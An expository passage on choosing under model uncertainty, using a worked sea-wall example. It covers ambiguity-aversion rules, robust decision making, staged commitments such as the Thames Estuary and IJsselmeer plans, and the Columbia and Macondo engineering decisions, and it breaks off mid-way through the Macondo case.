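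*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1998) reports that in Kolstad's numerical model, investment in cutting emissions was lower when the money was unrecoverable, but no higher when the gases were permanent. The two-period example suggests one way this can happen. If *k* is either 0 or 2, a country that expects to learn which should emit 0.5 in the first period. If the gas then proves harmful, the country will stop emitting but won't want to remove any gas, so being unable to remove it doesn't change how much the country should emit in the first period.

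In 1997, Alistair and David Ulph studied emissions without including unrecoverable investment. In a two-period model, they found a condition under which permanent gases lead to lower emissions now. The condition no longer held when they extended the model to many periods. According to Narain and Fisher, emissions with permanent gases in those simulations were higher if people expected to learn than if they didn't.

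Narain and Fisher objected that these results depended partly on how irreversibility was defined in the models. In the earlier models, cutting emissions also could not make a catastrophe less likely. When Narain and Fisher let the chance of catastrophe rise with the amount of gas in the air, the case for acting early became stronger. They found a larger effect from permanent gases than from unrecoverable investment. That ranking is fragile, because a two-period model with the same ingredients gave a much larger effect for unrecoverable investment.

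Whether to wait also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect* compares two models of when to pay for a permanent cut in emissions. In Pindyck's model, the uncertainty is about how much society will value the damage, and greater uncertainty is a reason to delay. In the paper's own model, the amount of pollutant in the environment fluctuates unpredictably, and damage rises faster than that amount. When the fluctuations are small, neither the irreversible cost of the cut nor the irreversible damage from waiting clearly outweighs the other. When they are large enough, the best policy is to cut emissions immediately.

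Saphores and Carr's result depends on the shape of the damage curve. If damage is the square of the amount, a steady amount of 10 does damage of 100, but an amount equally likely to be 5 or 15 does damage of 125 on average. Larger fluctuations therefore make waiting more harmful as well as more informative. A government that wants to postpone a cut because the science is uncertain would need to show that the benefit of the extra information outweighs the extra damage.

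## How should one choose when every available model may be wrong?

The sea wall calculation assumed that the final simulation is right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the simulation has a probability *q* of being irrelevant to this coast, in which case its report is no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy is then

0.8 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5 × *q* = 0.8 − 0.3*q*.

This raises the expected cost of waiting from 35 to 35 + 15*q*. Building now still costs 40, because the wall works equally well whatever the simulation reports. Waiting is therefore cheaper only if *q* is below one third. At *q* = 0.5, the simulation is right 65% of the time and waiting costs 42.5, so the town should build now. (If *q* is above two thirds, no report would change the town's decision, and waiting costs 45.)

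Doubt about a coming simulation result pushes a town towards whatever it would do without that result. Here that means building sooner, although people often cite doubts about a model as a reason to delay, because the town would be waiting for a report that it couldn't trust much. If the chance of high hazard were 30% instead of 50%, going without a wall would cost 33 on average, and a town with no simulation shouldn't build, so doubt would favour not building.

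### Three rules for the same table

Even if the simulation is certainly relevant, the best plan depends on how the town compares costs. The table gives the average cost of each plan for each level of hazard. For example, waiting costs an average of 62 if the hazard is high, because the town loses 10 in the first year, then has an 80% chance of paying 40 for the wall and a 20% chance of losing 100 without one.

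| Plan | High hazard | Low hazard | Expected cost at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 62 | 8 | 35 | 62 | 22 |
| Never build | 110 | 0 | 55 | 110 | 70 |

A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the actual hazard. If the hazard is high, the best plan costs 40 and waiting costs 62, so a town that waited has a regret of 22. Waiting has the smallest maximum regret and the lowest expected cost, but building now has the lowest worst-case cost.

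The last two rules don't require odds, which is attractive when nobody trusts the models, but they depend heavily on what the analyst puts in the table. Suppose someone proposes a model in which the hazard is high and the wall traps floodwater, so a town with a wall loses 120 in total. Never building then has the smallest worst case, at 110, however far-fetched the new model is.

The regret rule also depends on which plans are on offer. Suppose an insurer offers a contract that would leave the town 15 units worse off if the hazard is high and 130 worse off if it is low. All three rules reject the contract, but it lowers the best possible cost under high hazard from 40 to 15. This raises the largest regret from waiting to 47, while the largest regret from building stays at 40, so the regret rule now favours building.

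### Averaging over models

The town's advisers may also disagree about *q*. Suppose one adviser trusts the simulation completely (*q* = 0) and another thinks it has an even chance of being irrelevant (*q* = 0.5). The first puts the expected cost of waiting at 35, and the second puts it at 42.5. If the town gives them equal weight, *q* is 0.25 and the expected cost of waiting is 38.75, so the town should wait.

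Averaging lets the town compare expected costs and update the weights with Bayes' rule as partial results arrive, but somebody has to choose the starting weights. In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) describe how difficult this is for hurricane insurers. RMS, a leading modelling firm, averages 13 models, some of which contradict one another about whether the Atlantic will return to a cooler, quieter phase.

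Such firms usually weight models by how well they reproduce past hurricanes. The standard record for the Atlantic coast of the United States contains about 300 storms, only a third of them major, and covers at most 120 usable years. But British regulators require insurers to hold a portfolio that would bankrupt them no more than once in 200 years. The weights also depend on the scoring rule, and experts disagree about which of the many rules to use.

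An average also hides how much the models disagree. The average is 1% whether ten models all give a 1% chance of a hurricane or five give 0.1% and five give 1.9%. Some insurers allow for this disagreement by doubling the average, but they have no principled reason to double it rather than, say, increase it by a tenth.

### Choosing for the worst plausible probability

Many people prefer known odds to unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and they feel the same about black. No single probability explains both preferences, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

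*Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives a rule that fits such preferences. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities instead of one, calculates the expected result of each option under each one, and chooses the option whose lowest expected result is highest. If *q* could be anything from 0 to 0.5, waiting has an expected cost of up to 42.5, so the town should build now. This rule is less extreme than minimising the worst case in the table, because it averages over high and low hazard.

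After a partial result, this rule and averaging can lead to the same decision. Suppose the modellers test the simulation on ten similar coasts where the hazard is already known, and each adviser updates by Bayes' rule. If the simulation is right about eight coasts, the doubtful adviser's *q* falls from 50% to about 13%. Waiting then costs at most 36.9 and is the better choice under both rules. If the simulation is right about only six, building now is better under both. The rules lead to different decisions only if it is right about exactly seven.

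Without such a test, the decision depends on which values of *q* the town considers credible. If the highest were 0.3, waiting would cost at most 39.5 and the town would wait under the same rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if using a set of probabilities, but their result doesn't specify which probabilities a town should include. Coastal planners face this problem with sea-level rise, because the highest projections for 2100 vary greatly between assessments (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018, *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*). A planner who sets the worst case too low will be overconfident, and setting it too high may waste money.

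*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) gives a rule that falls between averaging and planning for the worst case. The town still weights each adviser, but it converts the expected costs into penalties, which rise faster than the costs, and averages those instead. Suppose an expected cost of 40 has a penalty of 1, and the penalty doubles with every 5 extra units. The advisers' figures of 35 and 42.5 then have penalties of 0.5 and 1.41. With equal weights, the average is 0.96, which is less than 1, so the town should wait. If the penalty instead doubles with every 2.5 units, the penalties are 0.25 and 2, the average is 1.125, and the town should build now. As the penalty becomes steeper, the rule approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule.

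The smooth rule usefully separates the town's beliefs from its dislike of ambiguity, so a partial result changes the weights but not the penalty. But the town must justify both the weights and the penalty. Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave the rule another foundation, including a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief seems reasonable for daily weather forecasts, but less so for a sea wall that a town builds once.

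### Fearing small distortions of one model

A town may have one good model and no list of rivals. Robust control, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted from engineering for use in economics, addresses this situation. In Hansen, Sargent and colleagues' *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), the decision-maker fears that the truth is a distorted version of the model and prepares for the worst distortion below a certain size. The size is the relative entropy,

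sum of distorted probability × ln(distorted probability / original probability),

which is small when data would take a long time to reveal the distortion.

The next table shows the smallest distortion that makes waiting cost as much as building now. In the original model, the simulation is 80% accurate.

| True hazard | Simulation reports | Cost of waiting | Original probability | Distorted probability |
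|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 50 | 40% | 42% |
| High | Low | 110 | 10% | 14% |
| Low | High | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Low | Low | 0 | 40% | 34% |

The relative entropy of this distortion is only about 0.011. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory to judge how much distortion a decision-maker should fear, given the available data. With records from 20 similar towns, a test that picks the better-fitting of the two models would be wrong about 37% of the time. The town therefore can't rule out the distortion, and robust control favours building now. With records from 500 towns, the test would be wrong about 5% of the time, and the town could reasonably ignore distortions of this size.

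Robust control is less helpful when the original model leaves something out entirely. If that model assigns zero probability to a wall that traps floodwater, any distortion that includes one has infinite relative entropy, so the town will never consider it. The town also has to decide how often a test must fail to distinguish a distortion from the original model before it takes the distortion seriously.

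### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

A town might accept a rough estimate of *q* when choosing a park bench but not when choosing a sea wall. Brian Hill's confidence approach builds this difference into the decision rule by requiring more confidence when the stakes are higher. Roussos and colleagues adapted it for decisions that use several models.

The town first writes down a series of claims about *q*, each less precise than the one before, and judges its confidence in each. It might have low confidence that *q* is exactly 0.2, medium confidence that it is between 0.1 and 0.3, and high confidence that it is between 0 and 0.5. It then decides how much confidence a decision this important requires and applies a rule such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's to the range that it holds with that confidence. If medium confidence is enough, waiting costs at most 39.5 and the town should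 wait. If the town needs high confidence because a loss of 110 would ruin it, waiting could cost 42.5 and the town should build now. As partial results come in, the town may be able to narrow the range without losing confidence in it.

Roussos and colleagues illustrate the approach with an insurer that will pay $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models, with invented outputs, put the chance of a hit between 0.61% and 0.92%. The insurer has to cover its expected payout plus $5,000 for holding capital.

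| Method | Chance used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Double the average | 1.44% | $6,440 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |

To set the medium-confidence price, the insurer takes the five best-scoring models and uses the highest chance among them. At high confidence, it would use nine models. Roussos and colleagues argue that the medium-confidence price allows for disagreement between the models without the excessive caution of doubling the average.

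This example ranks the models with a scoring rule, though Roussos and colleagues had already criticised such rules. They reply that wider ranges give some protection against a badly chosen starting point, and that an insurer that cannot defend a ranking or build narrower ranges another way should use the whole range. The insurer also moves the boundary between medium and high confidence because the modellers distrust one of the ten models for this region. That is sensible, but an insurer could also adjust the confidence levels to get the price it wants, so it would be safer to fix them before calculating any prices.

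### Starting from the decision

All of these rules start with a description of what might happen, with or without probabilities, and end with a choice. Robust decision making instead starts with a plan and uses many simulation runs to find the conditions under which the plan fails. Robert Lempert of the research organisation RAND, who helped develop the method, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) that it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

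Sriver and colleagues applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles, which had to decide whether to protect a container terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next major upgrade. Protection would be much cheaper then than at any other time, and they assumed it would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade. Without protection, frequent flooding might force the port to rebuild the terminal early.

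The analysts used ordinary probabilities for the steady part of sea-level rise, which two centuries of observations help to constrain. They used only ranges for a sudden acceleration as land ice melts (up to 30 millimetres a year, starting at any time between 2010 and 2100), for the terminal's lifetime, and for how much flooding the port would tolerate. They sampled 500 combinations of these deeply uncertain values to find the conditions in which protection would pay for itself. They then calculated how likely those conditions would have to be to justify the expense, and only afterwards asked whether the science supported a probability that high.

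For the sea wall, suppose *r* is the probability that the doubtful adviser is right. Waiting then costs 35 + 7.5*r*, so building now is better only if *r* is above two thirds. The council members need to agree only on whether *r* is above two thirds, and a partial result matters only if it could move *r* across that threshold.

The port still had to judge whether the dangerous conditions were likely enough, so robust decision making doesn't remove the need for probabilities. It also can't find failures under conditions that the runs didn't include. Sriver and colleagues reached similar recommendations when they used a full set of probabilities from the start. Their method has the advantage of showing which disagreements matter. They also note that treating a well-understood uncertainty as a deep one mostly requires extra computing, while the opposite mistake can leave a plan exposed to conditions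 that nobody examined.

### When information widens the range

More research doesn't always bring estimates closer together. Sriver and colleagues note that assessments of future sea-level rise have diverged in recent decades as models and understanding improved. When uncertainty is expressed as a set of probabilities, in some cases the range will widen whatever the new information turns out to be, an effect that Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) call dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

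In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The chance of black is exactly 50%, because any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. But once a player learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%.

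Now suppose the player can bet on black, winning 3 units if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Before the player learns which urn the coin selected, the bet has an expected gain of 1. Afterwards, its lowest expected gain is −1, so a player who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule will refuse it. The player can foresee this and will pay almost 1 unit not to find out. Good's theorem that free information never does harm on average doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a single probability for each event.

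The same thing could happen with a sea wall. Suppose a neighbouring town faces the same costs and has to decide today whether to build, but can first get a free survey. The survey is equally likely to show that an offshore sandbank is growing or shrinking. According to one model, the chance of high hazard is 60% if the sandbank is growing and zero if it is shrinking. A second model predicts the reverse.

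Both models give a 30% overall chance of high hazard, so without the survey the town should go without a wall, at an expected cost of 33. Whatever the survey shows, one of the models will then put that chance at 60%. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the town will then build the wall for 40, because going without one could have an expected cost of 66. The town would therefore pay up to 7 units to avoid seeing a free survey.

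This looks irrational, and some critics conclude that a decision-maker should use a single probability. A town that gave each model equal weight would still estimate a 30% chance of high hazard after the survey, so the survey would neither help nor harm it.

Bradley and Steele blame the decision rule instead. They compare a set of probabilities to a committee in which each member holds one. A member who is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X would, after learning which urn the coin selected, bet only if it was X. That member would expect to gain 1.5 this way, compared with 1 from betting without learning the urn. Every member would be willing to learn the urn if they alone controlled the later bet. The members avoid the information only because they know that the committee will disagree and refuse to bet.

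Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that rejects an option only if every probability in the set favours another one. They prove that this rule may permit paying to avoid free information but never requires it. This removes the worst of the problem, but the rule gives little guidance. After the survey, it would allow the neighbouring town either to build a wall or to go without one.

Another solution is to settle on a plan before seeing the survey and stick to it. If the council commits to building no wall whatever the survey shows, the expected cost is 33 under both models, so the survey can't do any harm. However, the council would have to keep to that plan even though one model would then give a 60% chance of high hazard, and residents might not let it.

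The town's original 30% estimate was precise only because the two models' opposite predictions cancelled out. If the town could also learn which model is right about the sandbank, it would build only when the chance of high hazard was 60%, and its expected cost would fall from 33 to 20.

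## When can a commitment be made in stages?

So far, the town's options have been to build the whole wall now, wait a year without protection, or never build. Suppose the work can also be split into stages. The town first spends 3 units on temporary defences that prevent the first year's flood losses and then wear out. When the simulation results arrive, it can either complete the wall for another 38 units or stop. Building the wall this way costs 41 units in total, 1 more than building it all at once.

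Suppose the simulation is certainly relevant to this coast. Half the time it reports a high hazard, and the town pays 38 to complete the wall. Otherwise the town stops, which leaves a 20% chance of losing 100 in later years. The expected cost is

3 + 0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × 20 = 32.

Waiting costs 35 and building now costs 40. Compared with waiting, committing in stages costs the town an extra 3 but avoids an expected first-year loss of 5, and half the time it also saves 2 on the wall.

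If the simulation has a probability *q* of being irrelevant, staging costs 32 + 15*q*.

| Plan | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 35 | 38.75 | 42.5 | 110 |
| Build in stages | 32 | 35.75 | 39.5 | 103 |

Staging is better than building now if *q* is below about 0.53. Above 0.6, the town would complete the wall regardless of the simulation's result, so staging never costs more than 41 on average.

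The town's two advisers put *q* at 0 and 0.5, so they disagreed about whether to wait or build now. Both should prefer staging, so the council no longer has to decide which of them is right. But staging still leaves a 10% chance that the town will stop after a wrong report and lose 103 in total. If that loss would ruin the town, so that the town counts it as more than 183, it should build now.

### Learning from the first step

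The temporary defences give the town time but no information about the hazard. Some partial steps also produce information. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) distinguishes between two benefits of learning. "Waiting value", a more general form of quasi-option value, comes from information that arrives whatever people do in the meantime. "Testing value" is the extra expected gain when a partial step can also produce information. For example, an oil company is more likely to find out whether a site holds oil if it drills deeper, but deeper drilling also does more damage.

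Their formulas give a surprising result, which an invented forest example illustrates. An authority can clear any share of the forest now, and keeping all of it for the first period costs 0.3 units in lost income. After that, the forest is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or to be a heavy burden, and the authority will clear whatever is left unless it learns that the forest is valuable. Outside research has a 50% chance of settling the question in time, so the authority has a 25% chance of learning that the forest is valuable. Keeping the forest therefore gains only 0.25 units on average, less than the 0.3 it costs, so an authority that can learn only by waiting should clear everything at once.

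Now suppose that clearing part of the forest also provides information, and raises the chance of learning in time by half the share cleared. The authority should then clear 60% of the forest rather than all of it. That raises the chance of learning to 80% and the chance of good news to 40%, so the expected gain from the remaining 40% of the forest, which is the testing value, is 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.04.

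The effect reverses if keeping the forest costs only 0.2. An authority that could learn only by waiting would keep the whole forest, for an expected gain of 0.05. If clearing is informative, the authority should clear 40%, for an expected gain of 0.09. Testing is again worth 0.04, but here it leaves less forest standing. Attanasi and Montesano conclude that testing tends to protect a resource when keeping it is expensive, because the authority then clears part of the resource instead of all of it.

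The result depends on how much a small step reveals. Attanasi and Montesano note that felling a few trees gives little evidence about whether a species would die out if the whole forest were cut down.

The town could also learn from its first step by building a short stretch of permanent wall with instruments to measure the waves. If the measurements raised the accuracy of the final report from 80% to 90%, the expected cost of staging would fall from 32 to 27, so the instrumented stretch would be worth up to 5 extra units.

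### Drilling one section at a time

Oil drillers commit to a well one section at a time. They can't undo a section after drilling it, but before choosing the next one, they can use measurements of the surrounding rock from instruments near the drill bit. *An interactive sequential-decision benchmark from geosteering* (Alyaev, Bratvold and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop in Stavanger where geoscientists competed against an algorithm at making these choices.

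Each player steered a simulated well through layers of shale, trying to reach one of two layers of sand and stay near its top. Players saw 120 possible versions of the rock. At each of up to 14 steps, they could change the well's angle by at most 2 degrees or stop drilling. After each section, the computer simulated measurements of the rock within 4.8 metres of the drill bit and used them to update all 120 versions. Thicker sand earned more points, and every metre drilled had a cost.

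For each possible next section, the algorithm worked out the best way to continue in each of the 120 versions of the rock. It chose the section with the highest average score, drilled it and repeated the calculation with the updated versions. This method overestimates how much the driller will learn, because it plans as if drilling the next section would reveal the rock completely. To compensate, the algorithm gave later sections less weight.

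The algorithm scored higher than 28 of the 29 geoscientists whose results counted, and nobody beat it in more than one of the three rounds. The true rock was the same in the last two rounds, but few geoscientists steered similar wells in both, and those who did scored fairly low. The highest scorers tended to bet early on one layer, which Alyaev and colleagues attribute partly to chance. If all the players had picked a layer at random, about four would have chosen the better one in all three rounds.

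This is weak evidence about real drilling. The players had about six minutes per round with an unfamiliar program, and some said afterwards that the competition had led them to take more risks. The computer also generated the true rock from the same distribution as the ensemble, so there was no model discrepancy. In a real well, a geoscientist might notice that none of the 120 versions looks right, which the algorithm can't do. The contest shows that people find it hard to use partial results consistently, but it doesn't show how much better staging is than fixing the whole route in advance, because everyone drilled in stages.

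### Planning what comes next

A driller has new measurements within a short time, but a government planning flood defences may have to wait decades. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe how to plan a sequence of actions over such a period. The main steps are:

1. Set measurable targets, such as a water shortage no more than once in ten years.
2. Simulate many possible futures to see when the current policy would miss the targets.
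3. List other actions and find the conditions under which each would stop meeting the targets. Haasnoot and colleagues call this an adaptation tipping point, and the date when it arrives in a given future is the action's "sell-by date".
4. Join the actions into pathways, in which each new action takes over when the one before it stops working.
5. Choose a few preferred pathways and work out what to do now to keep them open.
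6. Choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which the next action starts.
7. Carry out the first actions and watch the signposts.

They tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. The table lists some of the possible actions.

| Action | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make lake levels more flexible | 2030–2040 | None or minor |
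| Raise the lake 0.1 metres with existing structures | 2050–2060 | None or minor |
| Raise it 0.6 metres in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Raise it 1.1 metres in spring | After 2100 | High |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | Moderate |

Raising the lake by 1.1 metres at once would work in every future that Haasnoot and colleagues considered, but it would be expensive and may never be necessary. They suggest starting with flexible lake levels and more efficient water use. The government could keep the larger rise possible by restricting building outside the dikes and making sure any replacement sluices can cope with a higher lake.

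The sell-by dates came from expert judgement and earlier model results, because no model of the delta was fast enough to simulate every pathway. They also depend on the target. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the current policy would last about 30 years. Later model results suggested that those pathways matched a stricter target than intended, one shortage in 100 years instead of one in ten. Under the intended target, the policy might last about 50 years. Some policymakers keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to say when an action has stopped working.

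A trigger must come well before the sell-by date, because the next action takes time to prepare. Suppose a defence stops working once the sea has risen 30 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, work on the replacement has to start when the rise reaches 20 centimetres. If the rise then speeds up to 10 millimetres a year, the old defence will fail after ten years, with its replacement half finished. Planners can guard against this by setting the trigger for a faster rise than they expect, though they may then start work too early.

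### The Thames Estuary

London has used this kind of planning since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates that has protected the city from high tides since the early 1980s, will eventually need an upgrade or a successor. The Environment Agency, which runs it, has seven options for the end of the century, including upgrading the barrier, building a new one at either of two sites and providing space to store floodwater. According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the options now differ much less in their costs and benefits, so the agency is keeping all of them open. It will reassess them by 2030 and choose one by 2040.

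The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators. Its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) explains that one of them, sea level, helps it judge when to raise flood walls and when to build a new barrier. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* summarises its ten-year monitoring review, which found that sea-level rise had accelerated over the last few decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. The agency then brought two dates forward.

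| Step | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's upgrade or successor | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The last date didn't change because the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan expected, according to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). But the barrier's working life also depends on how often it closes. Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, since more would leave too little time for maintenance. They describe a simulation tool that projects closures from sea level, tides, storm surges, river flow and forecasting errors. Raising the walls upstream would reduce closures, because the agency could then let higher tides through.

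The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026, according to the update log of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, a Russian summary of the article. Unnamed officials said that heavy use had made the barrier wear out faster and hindered repairs. The barrier has closed more than 220 times since 1983, and the article included a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035.

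The outcome could be worse than that range. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, Ivan Haigh, who helped develop the simulation tool, was "fairly confident" that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, but only if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, reduced forecasting errors and eventually raised London's defences.

A decision in 2040 would leave 30 years to plan and build a replacement by 2070, but only 10 to 20 if London needs one between 2050 and 2060. The agency had moved the decision from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval, and the same reasoning now seems to favour an even earlier date. The reassessment due by 2030 could set one. All seven options are still open, which is useful, but keeping them open until 2040 could leave too little time to build the best one.

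### What staging needs

The town can build in stages because the temporary defences work without the rest of the wall. Half of a permanent wall would let the sea in at the open end. Even where a structure is useless until complete, its builders may be able to postpone part of the design. At Bridgwater in south-west England, workers kept building the lower part of a £249 million tidal barrier while engineers redesigned the upper part. The Construction Index's *Stemming the rising tide* (2026) reports that the new design cut the height of the towers from about 25 metres to 15. Rising costs prompted that redesign, but builders could respond to a late simulation result in the same way, provided the foundations suit both designs.

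Monitoring also has to detect a change before the damage occurs. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that changes in extreme events are hard to detect because extremes vary so much from year to year. Suppose the chance of a certain flood rises from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of seeing no such flood in the next 20 years falls only from 82% to 67%, so a town that waited for floods to reveal the change would probably learn of it too late. Sea level and land use change more gradually, so they make better signposts if they are closely linked to the damage.

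The people in charge must also be able to stop. In 2003, the US National Research Council recommended in *One Step at a Time* that the government develop underground repositories for nuclear waste in stages. The council distinguished "adaptive staging" from a fixed series of milestones. Under adaptive staging, managers would review what they had learned after each stage and could change the design or go back a step.

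However, in 1987 Congress had limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and it approved the site in 2002. Going back a step would have left the government with no other site. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, and in 2010 a new administration moved to withdraw the application before any waste had gone in. The project stopped because of a political decision, not a planned review. In 2012, a federal commission again recommended an adaptive, staged approach, this time with the consent of the communities involved.

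### How a first stage can take over

People find it harder to stop a project once they have spent money on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer asked people whether they would spend research money on a plane that radar couldn't detect, when a rival was already selling a better one. About 85% said yes when the company had already spent nine tenths of the budget and the money would be the last tenth. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only about 17% said yes to the same amount.

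The same pressure could remove the benefit of staging for the town. If the town completes the wall even after a report of low hazard, staging costs 41, which is more than building now. Suppose the town expects to complete the wall after a low report with probability *s*. Each time it does, it pays 38 to avoid an expected loss of 20, so the mistake costs 18 on average. The report is low half the time, so staging costs 32 + 9*s*. If *s* is above one third, the town would do better to spend the first year without defences.

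The opposite mistake is never to complete the wall, even after a report of high hazard, because the temporary defences make residents feel safe. This mistake is more expensive, with an expected cost of 3 + 50 = 53, almost as much as never building anything.

A first stage can also change which later steps are possible or worthwhile. In the drilling contest, players could turn by only 2 degrees at a time, so steering towards one layer of sand soon made the other hard to reach. On the IJsselmeer, the government could control flooding either by letting the lake rise with the sea or by installing large pumps to keep it at its present level. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, choosing the pumps would rule out storing more fresh water by raising the lake.

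The temporary sea defences could have a similar effect if developers build houses behind them. Suppose the new houses raise the later losses under high hazard from 100 to 200. After a report of low hazard, stopping would then have an expected cost of 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the town should complete the wall for 38. The town would build the wall whatever the result, at a total cost of 41, so the simulation would be worth nothing. The town could avoid this by banning new houses behind the defences until the report arrives.

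## What happened when engineers relied on models they had not fully tested?

Unlike the town in the sea wall example, engineers using a real model often don't know how frequently it is right, especially in conditions that its tests never covered. They may also have only days to make a decision that they can't reverse.

### Columbia and the Crater model

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, which would have to withstand the heat of re-entry about two weeks later. Film of the launch showed the strike but not the exact point of impact. Within two days, Boeing engineers had estimated the foam's size, speed and angle, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in August 2003 that the estimates "later proved remarkably accurate". However, the engineers had no tested model of what such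 a large piece of foam would do to the wing.

They used Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. For debris of a given density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to

length^0.45 × diameter^0.55.

Test data for Crater came from projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, a little larger than a golf ball. By the Board's best estimate, the foam was 400 times that size, and it was at most 640 times. For a cylinder of foam 20 inches long and 6 inches across, Crater's equation gives a hole about 11 times as deep as for a test cylinder 3 inches long and 3/8 of an inch across. Nobody had checked whether the equation still held for such large debris.

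Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the full thickness of a tile, which would expose the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. They reasonably noted that Crater ignores the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They also regarded it as "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than occurred in the tests. But those tests used small projectiles, so this tendency to overpredict was no more reliable for a large piece of foam than the equation itself.

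The leading edge of the wing has carbon panels instead of tiles. For these panels, the engineers used a similar formula based on 1984 tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that the panel would survive because foam is less dense than ice, and they did not analyze the panels further. According to the Board, nobody fully explained these assumptions to the managers.

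After the accident, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a panel from another shuttle. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the foam punched a hole 400 millimetres square, which surprised the testers. The panel had only cracked in an earlier test, when just a corner of the foam hit it.

The engineers could have learned much more during the flight. NASA staff asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to pursue the requests. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said of possible damage that "there is not much we can do about it", according to the transcript in Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*. Pictures would have been worthless if she was right, but nobody had established that she was. The Board later judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had discovered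 the damage early enough. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

Running Crater was reasonable because it was the fastest tool available. The result was a strong reason to ask for pictures, though it couldn't show whether the wing would fail.

### The cement at Macondo

In April 2010, BP was finishing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon rig. A crew had to pump cement into the gap between the steel pipe and the surrounding rock to stop oil and gas from rising through it. If the pipe is off-centre, the cement tends to flow up the wider side and leave channels of drilling mud on the narrower side. Devices called centralisers hold the pipe in the middle.

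Jesse Gagliano, an engineer at the contractor Halliburton, simulated the job several times. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the national commission on the oil spill describes the results.

| Date | What the simulation assumed | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | A well-centred pipe in an ideal hole | No significant channels |
| 15 April | The measured hole and 6 centralisers | Channels |
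| 15 April | 10 centralisers | Fewer channels, but still a significant amount |
| 15 April | 21 centralisers | Fewer still |
| 18 April | 7 centralisers | Channels and "SEVERE" potential for gas flow |

The rig had only six centralisers, so BP flew in 15 more. They were not the type BP's engineers expected, and John Guide, who managed the well from onshore, feared that they would slip and jam the pipe partway down. Installing them would also have taken ten hours, so he decided to use only the original six.

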